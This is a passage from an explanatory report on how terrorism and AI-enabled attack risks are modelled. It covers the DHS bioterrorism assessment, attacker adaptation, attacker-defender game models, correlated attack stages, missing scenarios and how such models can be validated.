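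Some of those faults made it hard to compare safeguards even if attackers never adapted. DHS had divided every agent's risk by the total, so that the 28 results added up to 1. A nationwide improvement in detection and response that cut expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds would not have changed any published number. The ranking also treated agents one at a time. Washburn (2008) pointed out in *Review of BTRA Modeling*, an appendix to the committee's report, that some measures might work against all contagious diseases. Because most of those diseases ranked low individually, such measures looked less attractive than they were.

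The committee also found a mathematical error in how the model handled groups that attack repeatedly until someone stops them. If each further attack gets through with probability λ, the expected number of successful attacks after a first success is

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

which is ten when λ is 0.9. The formula in the 2006 assessment gave 1.25. Even the correct formula assumes that λ stays the same, and the committee expected every probability in the tree to change after any detected attack, because the defenders would respond as well.

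### The department's defence

DHS (2008) replied to a draft of the review. It admitted only one mathematical mistake, which it said had not affected the results, and denied ignoring the fact that attackers are intelligent. The intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities. One committee member had agreed at a meeting in 2007 that an analyst could account for all this in a single number.

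DHS also criticised the proposed replacements, which assumed that attackers would choose whatever did the most damage. Even after a decade of modelling, the government could not always predict the damage from a biological attack, so terrorists were unlikely to know which early choice would lead to the worst outcome. A realistic model would need data on the damage that attackers expect to cause, which DHS said did not exist.

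This objection is a good reason not to treat the replacement models as forecasts, which the committee had not intended them to be. It described the result as a conservative estimate of risk, assuming an attacker who makes the best possible use of any weakness.

DHS also had evidence from a simpler decision analysis, which was run alongside the event tree and confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities. This gives some reassurance about which threats were worst at the time, but it doesn't show how attackers would respond to a new defence. DHS had also commissioned a poll of seven specialists. In a letter attached to DHS's reply, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell reported that five of them, including Garrick and Paté-Cornell, agreed that event trees are useful for terrorism risk. The other two had reservations about relying on such methods alone. The specialists were answering a general question,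 and some may not have been familiar with the 2006 assessment.

Ezell and von Winterfeldt developed the defence in their 2010 paper with Steven Bennett, who had managed the assessment at DHS, and two others. They argue that the probability of an attack is a statement of belief, based on what intelligence agencies know. Experts find it easier to say which of two attacks is more likely than to give an absolute probability for either, and a relative judgement is often enough to set priorities.

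Risk estimates would still be uncertain if they were expressed without numbers. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". One analyst who helped write it meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but readers at the State Department had understood something much lower. When he asked the others who had worked on it what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

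Ezell and colleagues propose accounting for adaptation by having experts estimate the probabilities under today's defences and again after any change. They see no fundamental difference between this approach and reactor analysis, where probabilities also depend on what the analyst knows. But they concede that it is nearly impossible to tell whether attackers have noticed a new defence or changed their plans because of it. They therefore suggest showing decision-makers the revised risk alongside the baseline.

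When the committee published its final report, DHS promised to adopt all its "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments.

### How a good estimate can misdirect spending

Gerald Brown, who had served on the committee, and Louis Anthony Cox responded to the 2010 paper in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They argue that this kind of analysis can increase risk even if its experts are unbiased and well calibrated.

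If attackers learn the results of a risk model, those results can influence which attack they choose. Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker might avoid the top two, because defenders may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may not work. That attacker would choose the third, so the attacks that experts considered most likely would not happen. Another attacker might trust the defenders' judgement and pick whichever attack they consider most likely to succeed, which would make any ranking prove correct, even a random one.

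Keeping the results secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, which is invented, an attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of working and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from each to 200,000. An attacker who learns nothing more will choose B, so defending B looks best.

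Now suppose the attacker can check in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will. If it won't, the attacker turns to A. The table gives the expected deaths.

| Defence | Attacker learns nothing more | Attacker can check B first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 |
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% are right in both columns, but the best defence changes.

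When the defender can't tell what attackers might find out, Brown and Cox recommend a "robust" choice, meaning the option whose worst result is least bad. Here that is splitting the defence, which leads to 144,000 deaths at worst, compared with 180,000 for defending B alone. But an analyst who thought there was only a 10% chance that the attacker could check B would expect about 50,000 more deaths from the split than from defending B alone. The split has lower expected deaths only if that chance is above 62.5%.

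They also wrongly suggest that the defender in this example is safest when attackers can check both options. Some attackers will then see that neither would work and give up, which reduces the number of attempts but not the harm. An attacker who can check both succeeds whenever at least one of the two attacks would work, which is 72% of the time. One who can check neither succeeds only 60% of the time.

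Historical records can mislead in a similar way. Brown and Cox invented the following record of past attacks:

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is easier than A for both groups, but A looks four times as dangerous in the bottom row, only because the elite attackers have usually chosen it. A defender who sees only that row will protect against A. If the new protection pushed everyone towards B, and the success rates for B stayed the same, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%.

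Calculating the risk separately for each group, as Righetti does for specialists and graduates, would reveal the reversal. But the defender would have to tell the groups apart, and would need more than 11 cases to be confident of the 91%.

### Modelling the attacker's choices

The review discussed several ways to derive attackers' choices from the model. The cheapest is a red team, a group of people who play the attackers and try to win. The committee recommended red teams for finding what defenders have overlooked, but a red team can't show how much to spend on one defence rather than another.

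A decision tree is an event tree in which some of the branching points are choices. The committee's chair, Gregory Parnell, proposed one drawn from the attacker's side, in which attackers' decisions are choices and defenders' actions remain chance events, because attackers can't be sure of them. The analyst starts at the far end of the tree, works out the expected damage on each branch, keeps the attacker's best option and moves back a stage. If route A works 10% of the time and route B 4%, the attacker chooses A. If the defender closes A, the analyst can recalculate the tree and find that the attacker switches to B, without needing new estimates from experts.

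In an attacker–defender game, the defender makes choices as well as the attacker. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments* (Brown, Carlyle and Wood, 2008) solves a small game of this kind with invented numbers. The defender can buy three protective options, alone or in certain combinations. The attacker sees the purchase and picks the attack that will do the most damage. The table shows the damage in arbitrary units.

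| Defence | Cost | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option 1 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Option 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Option 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Options 1 and 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Options 2 and 3 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

To solve the game, the defender finds the largest damage in each row and then picks the row within budget where that figure is smallest. With a budget of 3, the defender picks option 2, which limits the damage to 8. With a budget of 5, the defender picks options 1 and 2 together, which limit it to 5. With a budget of 2, the defender can do nothing useful, because the attacker will respond to option 1 with attack 1.

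Treating the attack probabilities as fixed would lead to a different choice. If experts put the chances of the three attacks at 20%, 50% and 30%, option 1 would leave an average damage of 6.6 and option 2 would leave 7.3, so option 1 would seem both cheaper and better. Option 1 would appear to cut the risk by a third, but an attacker who saw it could still do as much damage as before.

In the full version of the game, the defender also responds after the attack, using resources bought with the first investment, such as a vaccine stockpile. With a budget of 3, this lowers the worst damage from 8 to 6.5. Based on this version, Brown and colleagues advise publicising the response if it would reduce the damage from every attack by the same percentage, since it won't change which attack is worst and might deter people. If it works much better against some attacks than others, they suggest hiding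 it, in the hope that attackers will choose the ones it handles well.

To use the decision tree, analysts must specify the attacker's aims and beliefs about each option. The game instead assumes that the attacker wants to do the defender as much harm as possible. The calculated worst case is therefore an upper limit on the damage, even if attackers have other aims.

That limit can still be a poor guide to spending. If attackers always chose attack 2, whatever the safeguards, option 1 would leave damage of 5 and option 2 would leave 8. A defender with a budget of 3 who relied on the game would choose option 2 and pay more for worse protection.

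Adversarial risk analysis is a compromise between the two. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* explains that, unlike standard game theory, it does not assume each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. The defender assigns probabilities to what attackers might want and believe, works out the attacker's best choice in each case, and so gets a probability for each attack. Experts still have to supply uncertain numbers, but for attackers' motives instead of their actions. An advantage is that the model can recalculate the attacker's response to any proposed safeguard.

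### How far attackers would switch

Defenders of event trees reply that a safeguard can be worth having even if attackers respond to it. Switching routes takes time and money, and some attackers will give up. In the four-stage example, suppose half of the attackers would have used route A, and a quarter of those give up when they find it closed. Closing A then prevents 2.5 of the 20 expected deaths, compared with the ten a fixed tree would show. The National Academies committee added that better defences force terrorists to spread their efforts over more options, which gives the authorities more chances to catch them.

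The benefit of deterrence is harder to measure. Ezell and colleagues give the example of protecting airliners against shoulder-fired missiles, which analysts expected to deter terrorists from using them. Whether that saves lives depends on what those terrorists do next. A model that covers only missile attacks would show the same benefit whether they gave up or switched to an equally deadly kind of attack.

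Many attackers may also know little about the defences. If a share q of them can see that route A is closed and the rest choose blindly, expected deaths are

20q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 10q

If 30% of attackers are informed, closing the route reduces deaths from 20 to 13, or by 35%. Brown and colleagues assume that attackers will see any national-scale defence because it would cost too much to hide from taxpayers. That is plausible for a programme's existence, but less so for details such as where its gaps are. It also fits a well-organised group better than a lone attacker who has never studied the defences.

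The proposal to estimate the probabilities again after each new safeguard would give results too late, because a government needs to know how attackers would respond before it chooses a safeguard to buy. Experts would have to give a new set of probabilities for every candidate, and for every combination if safeguards interact. That is practical for two or three candidates but not for the 1,023 possible combinations of ten. The experts would also have to judge how much attackers had noticed, which Ezell and colleagues themselves consider nearly impossible.

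An analyst can rely less on judgements about how attackers will respond by calculating each safeguard's benefit twice, once with attackers who never change their plans and once with attackers who see every safeguard and switch routes freely. For attackers who try one route, closing route A prevents ten deaths a year in the first case and none in the second. Halving the success rate at production prevents ten in both. If the two safeguards cost the same, the production measure is at least as good however well informed the attackers are. If the ranking of the safeguards differs between the two calculations, the analyst has to find out whether attackers could detect the safeguard and whether they have another workable route. Those questions are hard, but narrower than the question of what a terrorist will decide.

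## Linked stages, missing scenarios and errors in the model itself

A model can have the right average at every stage and still give the wrong total, even if attackers never respond to safeguards. It may ignore links between stages, leave out other routes to the same harm, or be based on faulty reasoning. Ignored links and missing routes usually lead the model to underestimate the risk. Faulty reasoning matters most when the estimated risk is very small.

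### When one skill helps at several stages

So far, each stage of the invented four-stage attack has had a single success rate. Suppose instead that only half of the attackers are skilled, and that skill affects both production and release.

| Attackers | Production | Release | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled half | 0.095 | 0.7 | 0.0665 |
| Unskilled half | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.0335 |

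The averages for production and release are the same as before. Multiplying them gives 0.02, but the true chance of succeeding at both is 0.0335, about 1.7 times as high. With planning and materials unchanged, expected deaths are 64 a year instead of 38.

The AND rule requires the success rate at release among people who have succeeded at production. Skilled attackers make up half of those who try production but 95% of those who succeed at it, so the right figure for release is 0.67. An expert who says 0.4 has given the correct rate for attackers in general, most of whom never reach release.

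The size of the error has a simple formula:

average of (production × release) = average production × average release + covariance

The covariance is positive if people who are better than average at one stage tend to be better at the other. Here each group is 0.045 away from the average at production and 0.3 away at release, in the same direction, so the covariance is 0.045 × 0.3 = 0.0135. If the people who were good at production were bad at release, the covariance would be negative, and swapping the two release rates in the table this way would cut expected deaths to 12 a year. A positive link is more plausible for most technical skills, so multiplying averages will usually understate the risk.

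Ignoring the link can distort a safeguard's estimated value even more than it distorts the estimated total risk. For example, a measure that made release impossible for unskilled attackers but had no effect on skilled ones would lower the average success rate at release from 0.4 to 0.35. In a model that multiplies averages, it would appear to prevent 4.75 deaths a year, or 12.5% of the risk. But unskilled attackers hardly ever reach release, so the measure would really prevent about half a death a year, less than 1% of the risk.

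AI creates a further link, because the same system can help at several stages. Jackson and colleagues expect a system that helps with one part of a cyberattack to help with others too, and they find that most current models assume independence without a good reason. Suppose an analyst thinks a new AI system has a 50% chance of doubling the chance of success at production and a 50% chance of doubling it at release. If these two effects are independent, expected deaths average 86 a year. If the system helps at both stages or neither, they average 95. The average changes little, but the chance of the worst case, 152 expected deaths a year, rises from 25% to 50%.

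### Separate groups and Bayesian networks

The simplest remedy is to calculate the risk separately for each type of attacker, as Righetti did for specialists, graduates and everyone else. Anterola and colleagues do something similar in their biological model, where each stage's probability depends on the attacker's expertise. Their cyber model does not make this adjustment and omits links between stages. They say it is disputed whether experts' estimates would fully capture the dependence, even in the biological model. In the invented example, splitting the attackers removes the whole error only because everyone within a group is identical. Real specialists differ from one another, so some of the error would remain.

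A Bayesian network represents the links between stages directly, in a diagram. Each node is a variable, such as an attacker's skill or success at production, and each arrow shows that one variable changes the probabilities of another. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Krystal Jackson, Deepika Raman and four co-authors, 2026) proposes using these networks to estimate how close an AI system is to a risk threshold.

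For the invented attack, the analyst would add a node for skill, with arrows to production and release. The network would then give the correct 0.0335. The analyst can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. If investigators learn that someone has succeeded at production, the chance that this person is skilled rises from 50% to 95%, and the chance that they could manage release rises from 40% to 67%.

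Modeling the links between stages requires estimating more probabilities. A plain four-stage chain needs four. If skill has two levels and affects every stage, the network needs nine: one for the share of skilled attackers and eight for the stages. If access to AI also affects every stage, it needs 18. A single yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no influences would need 1,024. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about correlations, noting that five parameters form ten pairs and ten form 45. They warn that the numbers describing the links can be so uncertain that including them defeats the purpose.

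*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* suggests starting with expert estimates and updating them as data arrive. Each estimate is weighted as if it came from a sample, and the more confident the expert, the larger the sample. Suppose an expert estimates a 5% chance of success at production, and a trial then finds ten successes among 80 people. If the expert's estimate counts as 20 observations, the combined estimate is 11 successes out of 100, or 11%. If it counts as 200, the combined estimate is 20 out of 280, or about 7%, so an overconfident expert can outweigh good evidence.

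The paper describes the ability to work with scarce data as a major advantage of Bayesian networks, and cites their use in ecology and in research on ship collisions. A network can produce a probability from very little data, but most of the information then comes from experts' opinions. The paper also acknowledges that someone has to keep reviewing the network's structure as well as its numbers. Ordinary Bayesian networks can't contain loops, so they can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. When data are scarce, splitting attackers into two or three groups may capture much of the benefit with far fewer numbers.

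### Scenarios nobody has listed

A risk model adds up the risks from the scenarios that someone thought to include. If the estimates for those scenarios are right and the scenarios don't overlap, the total is a lower bound on the overall risk. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought many current methods produce lower bounds of this kind. A lower bound can show which known routes are most dangerous, but showing that a system is safe requires an upper bound.

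The gap could be large. SaferAI's researchers identified 560 combinations for cyberattacks but modelled only nine scenarios. Many of the others are probably implausible or add little risk, but nobody has calculated how much they add in total.

An incomplete list of scenarios can also change the ranking of safeguards, because it omits some of the deaths that broad safeguards would prevent. In the original version of the invented attack, with 38 expected deaths a year, halving the chance that planning succeeds prevents 19. A medical response that reduced deaths from every biological attack by 40% would prevent about 15, so it ranks lower. Suppose the analyst has missed other biological attacks that the planning measure would not affect. If they cause more than 9.5 expected deaths a year, the medical response prevents more deaths overall.

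Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think the central limit of current risk analysis for advanced AI is its failure to list possible catastrophes. They attribute this partly to the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They propose "dark speculation", which combines systematically generating and refining scenarios with estimating their likelihood and damage as an insurance underwriter would.

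Kaplan and Garrick's extra entry for unlisted scenarios is a reminder that the list is incomplete, but it doesn't help identify the missing scenarios or the safeguards that would work against them.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a more systematic search. Their framework, from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, starts from the features of an AI system instead of a list of familiar attacks. It sorts them into four categories:

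- capabilities, such as planning;
- domain knowledge, meaning what the system knows about particular fields;
- affordances, meaning what its setting allows it to do, such as using other software;
- impact domains, the parts of society that it could affect.

Assessors work forwards from a feature to the harms it might cause, and backwards from a kind of harm to the features that could produce it. They consider how features interact, and how both competence and incompetence could be dangerous. They then estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

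This kind of search could find an unprecedented scenario that a review of past incidents would miss, but it is only as complete as its list of features. Assessors also have to choose which combinations to study, because they can't study them all. If each of the four categories had 20 entries, there would be 160,000 ways to pick one from each.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that no current method can guarantee safety, and they recommend leaving an ample margin in the assessment for risks that nobody can foresee. The size of that margin is a matter of judgement, but two teams that search separately can roughly estimate how many scenarios they have both missed. Suppose each team lists 20 scenarios and ten appear on both lists. Each team has found half of the other's scenarios, which suggests that there are about 40 in total, with ten on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations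 in the same way. If both teams have read the same papers, however, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also doesn't show how deadly the missing scenarios are.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a complete list with accurate links rests on an argument that may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

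P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. In the paper's example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens, so the reader's overall estimate should be about 1,000 times the report's.

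Subtracting P(X | A) from both sides shows which way the correction goes:

P(X) − P(X | A) = P(not A) × [P(X | not A) − P(X | A)]

The correction raises the estimate if the catastrophe's probability, given a flawed argument, is higher than the reported figure, and lowers it if that probability is lower. When the reported figure is moderate, a flaw might mean the true risk is smaller as easily as larger, but when it is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher.

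The published models of AI-assisted attacks don't give such tiny numbers. Righetti's baseline, for example, is 0.15% a year. If there were a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, and the true risk in that case were 0.5%, the overall estimate would rise to 0.185%. If the true risk in that case were 0.01%, it would fall to 0.136%. Neither change is large compared with the range Righetti already gives.

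The correction matters much more for a claim that safeguards have almost eliminated a risk. Suppose a developer calculates that its safeguards leave a one in ten million chance of catastrophe a year. If there is a 1% chance that the calculation is flawed, and a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year if it is, the overall annual risk is about one in 100,000. A further safeguard that cut the calculated risk tenfold would then lower the overall risk by less than 1%, unless it also worked if the calculation was wrong. Halving the chance of a flaw, perhaps by having another team redo the analysis, would nearly halve the overall risk estimate.

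Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into three types:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at between 20 and 40 million years because nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which heats the planet.
- **Model.** The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 released 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. Its designers understood the physics but had left one reaction out of their model.
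- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Calculation errors occur in models of attacks as well, such as the wrong formula for repeated attacks in the US government's 2006 bioterrorism assessment.

The rate of serious flaws in arguments is hard to estimate. One study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals' papers do. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws should be higher. Longer arguments also have more steps that could be wrong. A safety analysis for an American particle collider put the chance of one type of disaster below two in a billion per year, but the argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error,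 the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Two researchers found a gap in the argument after the collider had been running for five years, though the estimated risk was still extremely low after their correction.

P(X | not A) is even harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues say that people have very little idea what it should be, so the formula is better for showing that a tiny estimate is unreliable than for replacing it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. A court could ignore a risk that small, but the figure doesn't measure how likely the estimate is to be wrong.

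Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be flawed. Even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take the one-in-a-billion estimate at face value, the remaining 10% chance would raise it to about one in ten million.

An independent second argument can reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments about black holes: any that formed would decay quickly; even if they didn't, they would probably not behave in the way needed to pose a danger; and the survival of very dense stars shows that dangerous ones are not produced. A developer could similarly support a claim about its safeguards with a risk model, a trial and evidence from use, if they don't all rely on the same assumption.

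### Long chains and long lists

Some critics think multiplying stages is itself a source of error. Eliezer Yudkowsky warns in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people can make almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages. His main example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which multiply to about 2%. After Trump had passed four of the six, prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 74%, while Silver's numbers implied 25%.

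Yudkowsky attributes such errors to three habits. People fail to condition each stage on success at the earlier ones, they forget that there may be several ways through a stage, and they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Someone who wants a low answer will also be tempted to list more stages.

Estimating each stage without conditioning on success at the earlier ones is the same mistake as ignoring the link between production and release. Anyone who has passed several difficult stages is probably unusual, or is operating in unusual circumstances, so their estimated chance of passing the remaining stages should be higher. Yudkowsky thinks people find this adjustment hard even when they know the rule, because imagining an early success changes their minds less than seeing one does.

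When experts avoid giving high probabilities, the estimate for a long chain can be much too low. If every stage really has a 90% chance of success and an expert says 80%, the estimate for six stages is 26% instead of 53%. For 12 stages it is 7% instead of 28%.

The same habit has the opposite effect at very difficult stages. An expert who says 5% when the true probability is 0.1% makes the whole chain look 50 times as likely as it is. Experts could easily make that mistake about an attack that requires rare skills, just as forecasters overestimated the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial. Breaking an attack into stages therefore does not always make the estimate too low.

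Critics of Yudkowsky's argument object that the word "fallacy" lets people dismiss any multi-stage estimate without pointing to a mistake in it. One commenter on the essay recalled that the best forecasters in a large tournament used the method all the time. Yudkowsky had also criticised the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate, in about 30 steps, of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman describes the three habits as a way to get predictive modelling wrong. Some commenters could not find those errors in Kaufman's estimate, but another doubted that anyone could properly condition 30 events on one another.

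Differences in the probability assigned to each stage can compound into a much larger difference in the total. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe (one that permanently destroys humanity's future) required six conditions to hold and put the risk at about 5%. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), grouped the argument into three premises, assigned them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, and got 77%. Spread evenly over six conditions, the two totals correspond to about 61% and 96% per condition. Soares suspected that even 77% was too low, partly because of the multiple-stage problem, but he attributed most of the gap to a disagreement about the facts.

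The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse error, in which slightly overestimating the probability of each route in a long list can make an event look very likely. Suppose there are 20 independent routes to a harm and each has a 1% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 18%. If an analyst gives each a 3% chance, the result is 46%. The post reports that this calculation is rarely seen, and that people more often say there are many routes and let the reader assume the total must be high.

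An analyst's choice between a chain and a list can therefore influence the answer. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model with a later argument by Soares, in which any one of several conditions is enough for catastrophe. Both structures can be correct, since each stage of a chain may have several routes and each route may have its own chain. Analysts can look for bias by asking one group of experts how likely the attack is to succeed and another how likely the defences are to stop it. Answers of 6% and 70% would add up to 76% instead of 100%, so at least one group must be wrong.

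### Checking a model without any outcomes

Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but there are no records of an attack that has never happened. Jackson and colleagues note that a model can't be proved right without the outcomes it is meant to help prevent. Anterola and colleagues consider this a basic difference between biological attacks and cyberattacks, because records of cyberattacks can be used to correct a wrong estimate.

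*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* suggests adapting tests from psychology, where researchers also have to measure things they can't observe directly. The paper gives five examples.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Nomological validity | Does the structure match established accounts of how attacks unfold? |
| Face validity | Do experts agree that the model seems to measure the right thing? |
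| Content validity | Does it cover everything that matters? |
| Concurrent validity | Do its results agree with other measures, such as exercises in which testers play attackers? |
| Predictive validity | Given earlier data, does it correctly predict new incidents? |

A model that repeats its field's shared mistakes could pass every test in the table except the last.

**Sensitivity analysis** means changing the inputs to see how far the result moves. An error in an input matters little if the result hardly depends on it, but nobody should rely on a conclusion that plausible changes would reverse. In the invented attack, halving or doubling the success rate at production moves expected deaths between 19 and 76 a year. Varying the link between production and release moved them between 12 and 64 without changing the average at any stage. A good sensitivity analysis therefore also has to vary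 the model's structure, because an analyst who varied only the four averages would miss this effect.

Researchers can test parts of the model when harmless tasks can stand in for dangerous ones. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing trial results with the model's estimates before adding the results to the model. A trial can also test the links between stages if every participant attempts both tasks, even those who fail the first. At the rates in the invented example, about 20 of 1,000 participants would complete both tasks if the stages were unrelated, and about 34 would if skill linked them. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. With 153 participants, as in the laboratory trial, the figures would be about three and five, which are too close to distinguish.

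Ord and colleagues recommend checking a model against smaller and more common events. The invented attack is attempted 20 times every ten years. On average, ten attempts get past planning, about two get past obtaining materials and only 0.1 get through production. If police caught six people with the materials in ten years, the model would be hard to defend even though no attack had succeeded. Catching nobody would be weaker evidence, since police might have missed people who had the materials. Jackson and colleagues say near misses are poorly documented, so better reporting would make this check more useful.

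Comparing several models can show which assumptions matter. If two models with different structures give similar answers, the answer deserves more confidence, and if they differ, analysts can look for the assumption responsible. Weather forecasters also average their models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well, because they soon find out what the weather was. For rare catastrophes, the weights would have to come from judgement.

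Agreement between models also means little if they share inputs. Anterola and colleagues took their stage-by-stage cyber probabilities from SaferAI's ransomware model, so agreement between those parts of the two models would not independently confirm either one. Ord and colleagues suggest assigning one team to estimate the risk objectively and another to argue that the danger is real, then having the teams criticize each other's work over repeated rounds.

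A model can also become wrong after it has passed its checks. Participants in Jackson's workshop recommended recording the evidence for every assumption and updating the model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system. Updating it only on a fixed schedule might leave it out of date when progress is rapid.

**Dated predictions** let others judge a model later. Stephen Casper and co-authors published the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* in October 2026. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. In a pre-mortem, analysts imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why, much as a fault tree works back from a harm. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical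 terrorist attack may occur.

Publishing these predictions in advance prevents the authors from adjusting their account after an attack. But predictions about how an attack will happen don't test an estimate of how likely one is, and they can't be scored until an attack occurs. All nine also concern a single event, so one unusual attack could make several of them wrong at once.

Forecasts about parts of a model can produce evidence much sooner, as those about the 2025 laboratory trial did within months. If modellers published a forecast before every such trial, they would build a record that others could judge. That record would cover only the stages that researchers can safely test, not how many people attempt an attack or how many would die if one succeeded.

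## When an estimate is good enough to guide policy

A risk model can rank safeguards correctly even if its estimate of total risk is wrong. But a regulator deciding whether a risk is tolerable needs to know that the total is below some limit, even after allowing for attacks that nobody has listed. Jackson and colleagues argue that these decisions need different evidence. A lower bound, or just the direction of an effect, may be enough to set priorities, while enforcing a limit may require cautious assumptions and an upper bound.

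### Ranking safeguards and certifying a risk

An invented case shows where this claim holds and where it fails. Suppose all attacks come from either novices or experts, and three models give different expected deaths per year:

- the low model has 30 deaths from novices' attacks and 10 from experts';
- the scaled-up model has ten times as many of each, 300 and 100;
- the expert-heavy model has 30 from novices' attacks and 370 from experts'.

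Restricting AI help would prevent 60% of the deaths from attacks by novices and none of the deaths from attacks by experts. A faster medical response would prevent 30% of all deaths. Monitoring well-funded programmes would prevent 40% of the deaths from attacks by experts. The table shows the deaths each safeguard would prevent on its own.

| Safeguard | Low model (40 deaths) | Scaled-up model (400 deaths) | Expert-heavy model (400 deaths) |
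|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict AI help | 18 | 180 | 18 |
| Faster medical response | 12 | 120 | 120 |
| Watch well-funded programmes | 4 | 40 | 148 |

The ranking of the safeguards depends on the share of deaths each group causes, not on the total. The ranking is the same in the low and scaled-up models, whose totals differ tenfold, but it reverses in the expert-heavy model, which has the same total as the scaled-up one. Restricting AI help beats the medical response whenever novices cause more than half of the deaths, so an analyst who can defend the claim that they do can choose between the two safeguards without knowing the total.

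The total still determines how many safeguards are worth buying. Suppose each costs $30 million a year and the government would pay up to $2.5 million to prevent one expected death. Under the low model, it should buy only the restrictions on AI help, because adding the medical response would cost about $4.5 million per expected death prevented. Under the scaled-up model, it should buy all three safeguards.

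The choice of model matters even more if a regulator will tolerate at most 50 expected deaths a year. The low model's estimate is within that limit without any safeguards, while the scaled-up model's estimate is still 126 deaths with all three.

A lower bound can show that a risk exceeds a policy limit, but not that the risk is within it. Righetti's main AI scenario has a median of 14,000 expected deaths a year and a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. With a hypothetical limit of 50,000 expected deaths a year, the median would be below the limit and the top of the range would be above it. Even 305,000 is not an upper bound on biological risk, because the model leaves out states and larger organisations.

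According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic changed the rating in its February 2026 risk report from "very low" to "low" because the report had not considered the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had used those platforms over 11 months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's review of the conversations found no clearly concerning misuse, so the gap may have done no harm. But the rating was a claim about total risk, so it should have accounted for those platforms. A comparison of two safeguards for ordinary users could still have been valid despite the same omission.

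### Why biological thresholds have no number yet

Anterola and colleagues looked for a minimum capability threshold that companies could share. For cyberattacks, they propose that a model needs extra safeguards once it can complete an entire simulated 32-step attack in repeated trials. For biological attacks, they conclude that they cannot yet defend a numerical threshold.

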